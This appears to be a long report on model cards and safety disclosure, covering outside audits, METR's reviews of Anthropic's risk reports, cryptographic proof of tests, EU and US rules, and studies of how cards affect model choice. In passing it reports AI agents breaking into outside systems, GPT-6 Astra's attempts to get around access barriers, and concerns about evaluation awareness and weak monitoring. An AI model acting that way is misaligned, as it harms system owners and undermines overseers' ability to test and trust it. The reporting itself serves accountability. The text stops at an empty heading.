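- The model it tested is the one it released, with the same safeguards.
- It published the whole result, including the tests that went badly.
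- The conclusion follows from the result.

A card can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose a developer runs six tests on an early version of a model, publishes the four with good results and concludes that the released model is safe. Anyone who repeats those four tests may get similar scores, but won't find out about the other two by doing so.

### Rerunning public tests

The easiest check is to rerun a published test. This requires only the access that customers have, or a copy of the model if anyone can download it. METR, for example, has published three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement.

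An outsider who reruns a test and gets the same score has good evidence that the published figure is right for the current product. A different score is harder to interpret, since honest testers often get different results by using different prompts, tools or settings. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that reproducing a test may require the model's weights (its trained parameters).

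The results that matter most to safety are the hardest to check by rerunning tests, because developers usually measure dangerous abilities on a version of the model without safeguards, which customers can't use, and keep many of the test questions secret.

### Outside testing before release

Some developers give outside testers early access. These testers can vouch for results that the developer didn't produce, although the developer may still change the model before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that when such work involves non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. Readers who know that Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra can better judge how much weight to give its results.

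Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that testers disclose this kind of context as a matter of routine, either in a separate document or inside the model card. They drew up a template from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews. An audit card would cover six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the findings out of date
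- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- who chose them and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Throughout, the auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each topic 2 points for full disclosure, 1 for minimal disclosure and 0 for none. The average score was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. No report got full marks on either of the last two topics.

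All seven reports from outside testers (METR, Apollo and government AI safety institutes) scored 0 on selection and payment, and four scored 0 on access. Many of the 20 documents were developers' own reports. Developers may have thought it obvious who had chosen and paid the testers, but that doesn't explain the outside testers' scores. Like STREAM grades, these scores measure only what a report discloses.

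### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outsider who sees unpublished material can check whether the developer left anything out and whether its reasoning is sound. METR has done this for Anthropic several times, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The most instructive example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October. It concerns the August risk report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low.

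The three reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else from the company, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but didn't change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July 2026 was low, but its reasoning differed. Anthropic based its case on eight main claims. Some were about what its models could do, such as the claim that they were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others were about the models' alignment and the company's protections, such as the claim that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave much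 less weight to alignment training or safeguards.

The difference matters when reading later cards. A more capable successor to a well-aligned model might also be safe if it is trained in the same way. But if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason for reassurance weakens with every improvement, and Anthropic has released stronger models since July.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. An assessment with that weakness tells readers little, even when its conclusion is true. As an invented example, suppose you start with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high. If the assessors would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high, their report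 should reduce your suspicion only to about 8.6%:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086

If they would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same report would reduce it to about 1.2%.

Anthropic had acknowledged part of the problem by listing as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. METR (2026) had raised the same doubt in March about an earlier model.

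Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered this by reading more carefully.

Such reviews can also improve the documents they cover. When METR (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it issued two versions of its review, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even preparing for a review can reveal errors. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for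 METR in August noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Closer access and more redactions

Anthropic announced much closer access for outside evaluators five days before METR published its October review, so the announcement was not a reply to METR's criticism. The reason given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that a company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic and other companies had also promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance,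 and it decides what falls within them.

METR had already begun a larger project at Anthropic in August, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

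Anthropic redacted more when METR had more access. METR saw one document for its October review, and Anthropic redacted nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could have helped rival developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where redactions had mattered, and it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence showed.

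One difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report has become public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close it was to a doubling, the point that mattered most for Anthropic's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already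 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to do this job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

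METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Its October review was blunt about a company that could have blocked it, which is some evidence that these ties do not determine its conclusions. The ties could still affect which questions its staff think to ask. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic chooses to admit METR, while a bank has to admit its examiners.

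### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims against confidential records and examine the whole company instead of one model. Their plan covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several of the paper's many contributors work at organisations, including METR and Apollo, that already assess AI models and would presumably be candidates to carry out these audits.

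Since audits can differ greatly in depth, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Findings mostly about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of company-wide risks | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
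| 3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At present, no auditor can guarantee that a determined developer has not deceived it. An audit at the second level could still catch honest mistakes, which may be more common. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. A card that described such a safeguard in good faith would have been wrong, and rerunning a benchmark would not have revealed the error.

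Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, and they want continuous monitoring between deeper assessments. For misalignment risks, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a company more promising than checks on a single model at its public release. It tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents those companies use internally, which may include models that have no card yet.

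### Proving that a test was run

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. Before a test, the developer publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint calculated from the model's parameters. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different model with the same fingerprint. The developer can commit to the test questions and scoring program in the same way. It then has to show, without handing over the model, that the committed model produced the published score on the committed test.

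Secure hardware offers one way to check a reported test result. Some processors have a sealed area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The model and the test run inside it, and the chip signs a statement containing their fingerprints and the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on the open-weight model Llama 3.1. The design hides the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. If the service that answers customers also runs on such hardware, it can prove to them that they are using the tested model by showing the same fingerprint.

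This approach requires trusting the chip's maker. Researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken protections like this, so it is safer for someone other than the developer to host the test.

A zero-knowledge proof, which needs no special hardware, is a mathematical proof that a calculation was done correctly. Anyone can check it without seeing the secret data, but producing it takes a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proofs in under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. At 15 minutes per answer, proving a test of 1,000 answers would take 250 hours.

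Spot checks would reduce the time needed for proof. The developer first commits to all 1,000 answers, and the auditor then chooses 60 at random to be proved. Proving those 60 takes 15 hours. If the developer had altered 5% of the answers, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

A developer could still run a test ten times and publish the proof for the best run, unless it had to register every run in advance. The developer could also prove a result that hardly matters. For example, a proof of GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's blocked-command test would be valid, but a customer who saw only that proof would not learn of the model's failures on the similar "access denied" test.

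## What does the law require, and has it changed what is published?

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, but most of this documentation goes to regulators and business customers in confidence. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety reports, though it lets them summarise and redact.

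### The EU's documentation form

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, though some free and open-source models are exempt. Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or so widely used that they could seriously harm public health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety rules wrote that they had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

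Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice written by independent experts. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

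The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form that resembles the descriptive parts of a model card. Some kinds of readers receive more detail than others.

| Item on the form | AI Office (the EU regulator) | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
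| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | To two significant figures | To two significant figures | Nothing |
| Intended or prohibited uses | About 200 words | About 200 words | About 200 words |
| Search for illegal material in the data | Up to about 400 words | Up to about 400 words | Nothing |

Regulators see these entries only if the AI Office requests them, and it may request only what it strictly needs. Companies building on the model should receive the entries meant for them without asking, and can ask for anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider normally has 14 days to reply to such a request, and must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. The Code only encourages providers to consider whether to publish any of it.

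The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has no field for test results. It follows the detailed list in the EU AI Act's *Annex XI*, which mentions evaluation results only for models with systemic risk. A provider of a less advanced model could therefore complete the form without giving any refusal or error rates. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, summarises the Act more broadly, as requiring documentation of every general-purpose model's testing and the results of its evaluation.

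### The safety report for the most advanced models

Safety results go into a separate Model Report, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires for models with systemic risk. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes these reports as basically system cards that go to the AI Office. They are more demanding than most public cards, though. Each report has to include:

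- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the scoring method, the elicitation and any comparison with people
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the limitations of the safeguards
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not having used any

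Critics found some of this missing from public cards in 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded reports from three developers that year, and none of the developers had explained what results would have overturned their conclusions. The random samples are also valuable, because a developer that picks its own examples can leave out the embarrassing ones.

A developer must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first submits an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

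The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. The summary need only describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A developer could therefore give the AI Office excellent evidence while its public card stayed as vague as before.

The Code requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may do so in words instead of numbers. Its examples include a rating of "moderate", a table combining "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range multiplied by a range of damage in euros.

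The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable are stricter. For the main risks, developers must define "measurable" capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and must allow a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. A developer may still call the risk of a biological attack "moderate", but it needs a way to measure whether its model has reached the next tier. How strict this is depends on what the AI Office accepts as measurable. If expert opinion is enough, a tier such as "could replace a world-leading specialist" may qualify without a fixed score.

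### State laws and a voluntary federal accord

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenues over $500 million (BillTrack50), have extra duties.

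A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It must also publish a transparency report when or before it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm Steptoe, this report summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and the developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive information. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or metrics. Developers can include the required information in a system card or model card, so a company that already published thorough cards had little to change.

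Brookings, a think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments the state can enforce. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking a promise in the company's own framework. Because companies write those frameworks themselves, they have a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports critics' argument that the requirements could burden developers and inhibit innovation. That argument seems stronger against requiring a long list of tests than against requiring a summary of tests a company has already run.

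New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can explain very little of what developers have published so far.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. When President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the White House announced dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to.

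| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; announce a plan and schedule for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those safeguards; try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments is to publish the auditors' findings, so a company could meet every deadline without changing its next system card.

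Three major bills on frontier AI are also before Congress, but none had become law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Hospital software, federal buyers and a draft standard

The US health department's HTI-1 rule of December 2023 was narrower but required much more specific facts. From January 2025, makers of certified health-record software had to make available 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supplied. Such a tool might estimate which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The items covered the tool's purpose, inappropriate uses, training data, steps taken to make it fair, testing on outside data and measures of performance.

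The list resembles the 2018 model card template, and both work because they cover tools with a single purpose. A sepsis tool only has to detect sepsis, so a regulator can name the results that matter. For example, a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data needs to know whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like its own.

In December 2025 the department proposed to withdraw these "model card" requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on software makers. The case for withdrawal is strongest if hospital staff seldom open the information, since developers then pay to maintain pages that few people use. But even if doctors don't read the card, one specialist who checks it before the hospital buys the tool could protect every patient there. Without the rule, a hospital could still demand the same facts in its contract, though a small hospital has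 less bargaining power than a large chain.

The federal government is a very large customer and has that kind of bargaining power itself. In July 2025 the president ordered agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors for model, system or data cards, an acceptable use policy, material for users and a way for users to give feedback. But this guidance is meant to carry out the neutrality order, and a vendor could probably satisfy it with a card it had already published.

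Standards may eventually make such requests more uniform. A consortium convened by NIST, the US standards agency, has written a "zero draft", an early text meant as a starting point for a formal standards body. Bajcsy and Keyrouz say the September 2025 version has separate templates for datasets and models, and more detailed headings in appendices. Workshops and small writing teams develop the text, which is then meant to go to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

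ISO standards are normally voluntary, but this one could gain some legal weight in Europe because, under the Code's safety chapter, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz worry that this process is too slow for AI. They propose regularly comparing the templates with the cards people upload to Hugging Face and updating the templates to match common practice. That could add new kinds of technical information quickly, but it is a poor way to choose safety fields. Liang and colleagues found that people on Hugging Face usually described a model's training but seldom its limitations or evaluation, so a template that followed common practice too closely would drop the limitations and evaluation sections, which readers most need.

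### What changed after the duties began

Before these laws, a developer could publish a card late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. SB 53 now prohibits such a delay for any model it covers. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That case shows that a developer can still avoid a duty if it decides which models count, so both laws use the amount of computation as a dividing line.

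To test whether the laws changed anything, it helps to have the dates together.

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 in California |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to investigate and fine |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office's first formal requests for information |

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed safety results well before the first of these dates, so the laws cannot explain why their cards exist. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's safety measures with companies' public documents and found that several companies had already described practices matching most of the measures. The Code therefore largely formalized existing practice.

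The laws could still have improved the cards' content. OpenAI gave thresholds for its biological tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, which it had not done for o3 in 2025. This change came after the EU duties began, and the Code requires companies to give the reasoning behind conclusions they draw from such tests, so the law may have caused it. But McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM standard in the same month that the duties began, and Stein-Perlman had criticised the o3 report two months earlier. The models had also become more capable, which gave OpenAI more to explain. The cards don't show which of these factors led to the change.

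xAI is a better case for an effect of law, because it had so little custom to continue. It signed the Code's safety chapter, yet Campsie and colleagues found no extensive card for any of its Grok models before Grok 4.6 in August 2026. That was a year after the EU duties began and seven months after SB 53 took effect, but the same month that the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The threat of a penalty may have mattered more than the duty itself. Or xAI may have wanted to sell to businesses that expect a card, or decided that a more capable model needed one. With a single company, a coincidence in timing is weak evidence.

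Comparing companies that signed the Code with companies that did not would help isolate the effect of signing. Suppose that, from a list of 20 safety items, signatories' model cards gained six in a year and other companies' cards gained five. Only about one of the six gains could then be credited to signing, and companies that sign may have been planning to disclose more anyway. The comparison would also not measure the effect of the Act, which binds both groups.

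The EU duties have had little visible effect on what companies publish about training data and computing power. Four months after the duties began, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still earned almost no points for these subjects in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The documentation form covers many of the same facts, but companies can comply without publishing them, by keeping them ready for the AI Office. Companies also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

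The EU does require companies to publish a summary of the content used to train a model, but some seem not to have done so. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the first information requests went to more than thirty providers. It describes one line of inquiry into the safety of the most advanced models and another into copyright and transparency, the latter aimed particularly at companies that had not published training summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office.

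In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, says supervision was very cooperative before August 2026. He reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes technical discussions with companies as the preferred first step, with formal powers available if those fail. Under these powers, the Commission can demand access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, or have a model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

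After AI agents broke into outside systems in several incidents, a Commission spokesman warned in September 2026 that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Regulators may still lack the information and staff to act on that warning. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Code gives signatories at most five days to notify the AI Office of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. If Benifei is right, either the company did not think it had to report the incident, or the reporting system failed in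 one of its first real tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission has also opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers, and companies that build on a model and find its documentation inadequate. These companies may be the most useful for checking model cards, since they use the models every day and will notice when the documentation is wrong.

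### Does liability make reports more accurate or more guarded?

A developer can face legal action for publishing a misleading card. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive business practices of any kind, which could include claims in a card that no law required.

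Liability gives a company good reason to check its figures before publication, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove any sentence they might have to defend. A specific claim such as "The model refused 994 of 1,000 requests in this test" is informative and easy to defend if it is true, but "We take safety seriously" is even easier to defend and gives readers no information. Saying nothing about a subject is safest, unless the law requires an answer. Liability is therefore more likely to improve accuracy where a developer has to report a particular fact, as with the hospital tools, than where it can choose what to mention.

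What the law requires companies to publish depends largely on how it treats omissions. Allison-Hope and Wallace explain that in formal corporate reporting, omitting or obscuring a fact is as serious as misstating it if doing so could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 left out how close the company's private estimate of its research speed-up was to a doubling. The report's contents were consistent with that estimate, so a rule against false statements would not cover the omission. A rule on material omissions might have required Anthropic to disclose it.

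The FTC's inquiries are the first large test of these incentives. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

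Opening an investigation does not establish that a company misled anyone, and it is too early to see the full effect of this one on model cards. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, and both companies still published unflattering results that September, including GPT-6 Astra's attempts to get around access barriers and the fourth of Anthropic's security incidents. This is some evidence that the companies did not immediately stop disclosing such results, though they had probably done much of the work before they knew how far the inquiry would go.

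California's good-faith exception may reduce the pressure on developers to be vague. A developer that publishes an honest range for a risk, along with its method, has some protection if the estimate proves wrong. The protection is weaker if the developer can't show how it reached its conclusion, so companies have a reason to keep careful records even when they publish only a summary.

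## Do model cards change which models people choose and deploy?

One experiment suggests that a detailed model card can sometimes bring a model more users. But nobody appears to have tested whether the safety information in a card leads people to choose a safer model or use a model more carefully.

### An experiment with 42 models

In November 2022 Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models on Hugging Face and tracked their downloads. All 42 were among the site's 5,000 most-downloaded models, dated from 2021 or 2022, and previously had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the new cards, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged nearly 600 words. As controls, the researchers randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged.

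Comparing downloads before and after would not have been enough, because downloads rise and fall for many reasons. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much downloads changed for the models with new cards, then subtracted the change for the controls. To stop a few very popular models from dominating the result, they first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average. The formula is:

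Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × Treated × After

Y is the scaled weekly downloads. Treated is 1 for models with new cards and 0 for controls. After is 1 for the three weeks after the change and 0 for the three weeks before it. Downloads change by β₂ for the controls and by β₂ + β₃ for the treated models, so the difference, β₃, is the estimated effect of the cards. If downloads rose by 10% for treated models and 4% for controls, β₃ would be six percentage points. The method assumes that downloads in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the new cards.

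The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart.

| Cards uploaded in | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | 95% interval | Change for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | Not significant |

In the larger batch, the estimated effect is 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 points, which is practically zero. In the smaller batch, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between treated models and controls only about 1% of the time.

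Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, because people download fewer models then. This is not very convincing. The holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it cannot easily explain why the batches differed. The controls went through the same holiday, and in the larger batch their downloads rose slightly.

The researchers also point to the small sample, which is a better reason for caution. If one of the 16 models had doubled its downloads for an unrelated reason, the batch's average would have risen by about six percentage points. The overall result also depends on how the batches are combined. Counting all 42 models equally gives an average rise of about 12%, while giving more weight to the more precise batch gives about 3%.

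Even a reliable 29% increase in downloads would only be evidence that people used the models more, not that they used them more safely. If a card's warnings led people to reject an unsuitable model, its downloads would fall, and that drop would have counted as a failure in this experiment. The researchers also added whole cards, so they could not tell whether people responded to the instructions for running the model, the description of its limitations, or the presence of a card.

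### Why popular models have longer cards

Two studies from 2026 looked for a link between documentation and popularity without changing any cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,909 Hugging Face models, leaving out recent uploads, small models and those with fewer than two likes. It compared the most-downloaded 10% with the least-downloaded 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. Cards for popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code.

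However, the two groups overlap a great deal. If you picked one model at random from each, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if length and popularity were unrelated.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz instead measured how closely cards matched the draft template from the NIST-convened consortium. They counted how many of the template's words appeared in each card, then ranked the cards by that count and by downloads. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

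| Sample | Cards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100,000th model in order of downloads | 16 | 0.31 |
| The most downloaded or most liked models | 39 | −0.04 |
| Models with between 1 and 100,000 downloads | 92 | 0.33 |

With only 16 cards, a correlation of 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The correlation of 0.33 is more reliable but still weak. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that the correlation disappears among the most popular models because their developers have all documented them adequately. But shared words are a crude measure of quality. A long card will contain more of the template's words just because it is long, and the word "limitations" counts even if nothing useful follows it.

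Neither study can show that better cards attract users, because popularity may lead to better cards. A developer whose model has a million users gets more questions and has more reason to answer them in the card. In the 2022 experiment, for example, Liang and colleagues wrote 600-word cards for 42 models that were already popular. A third factor could also cause both, such as the size of the developer, since a large company has staff to write documentation and a name that attracts users. Wu and colleagues did not control for developers' reputations, and they present their findings as practices that popular models share, not as causes of popularity.

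Longer cards and more code examples also have little to do with safety. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the 66,909 cards covered risks or limitations. They searched 18 popular cards for sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse and found them in 12, but they did not search unpopular cards.

Chae and colleagues did count safety terms and found no link with downloads. They conclude that user demand is not driving this kind of documentation. That is a reasonable interpretation, but all 500 of their models were popular, so the study could not detect a difference between popular and obscure ones.

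### How engineers choose a model

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had shared models on Hugging Face. The interviewees typically looked for models built for their task, narrowed the list, then downloaded a few and tested them. Most narrowed the list by popularity, which they took as a sign that other people trusted the model. This habit can keep a poorly documented model popular. At the time, the ninth most-downloaded model on the site had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card.

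The engineers did want better documentation. Ten of the 12 complained about missing details, and nine said that a model's real performance often differed from what its developer claimed. Many of their requests were for practical details, such as hardware requirements, training settings, licences and more information about the data. An engineer who has found several cards to be wrong also has good reason to rely on tests instead.

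In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked more directly about risk. They interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing models and surveyed 86. Most respondents took the risks seriously. For example, 78% rated harmful, biased or inappropriate output as a very or extremely important problem. But only five of the 16 interviewees described reviewing information about a model's ethics or robustness, and their sources included research papers and benchmarks.

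Gao and colleagues found that 14 of the 16 developers they interviewed tested their systems for failures, but that developers focused on testing later in a project and often neglected risk when choosing a model. By the time they test, a team may have built much of its product around the model, which makes switching difficult. Eight of the developers trusted that the companies behind the models had taken precautions. Only two worked on safety-critical systems, and people choosing a model for a hospital or a self-driving car may be more careful.

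Test scores seem to help people more in choosing between models than in deciding whether to use one at all. *More than Marketing?* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 people in academia, industry and policy, who were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. Those working on products and policy often found benchmarks insufficient for decisions about real use, and developed their own tests or used other kinds of evaluation.

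If this is typical, a card may affect which models a company shortlists more than which one it deploys. However, all three studies relied on people's accounts of their own habits, and none observed people choosing a model.

### What hospitals and other buyers do with cards

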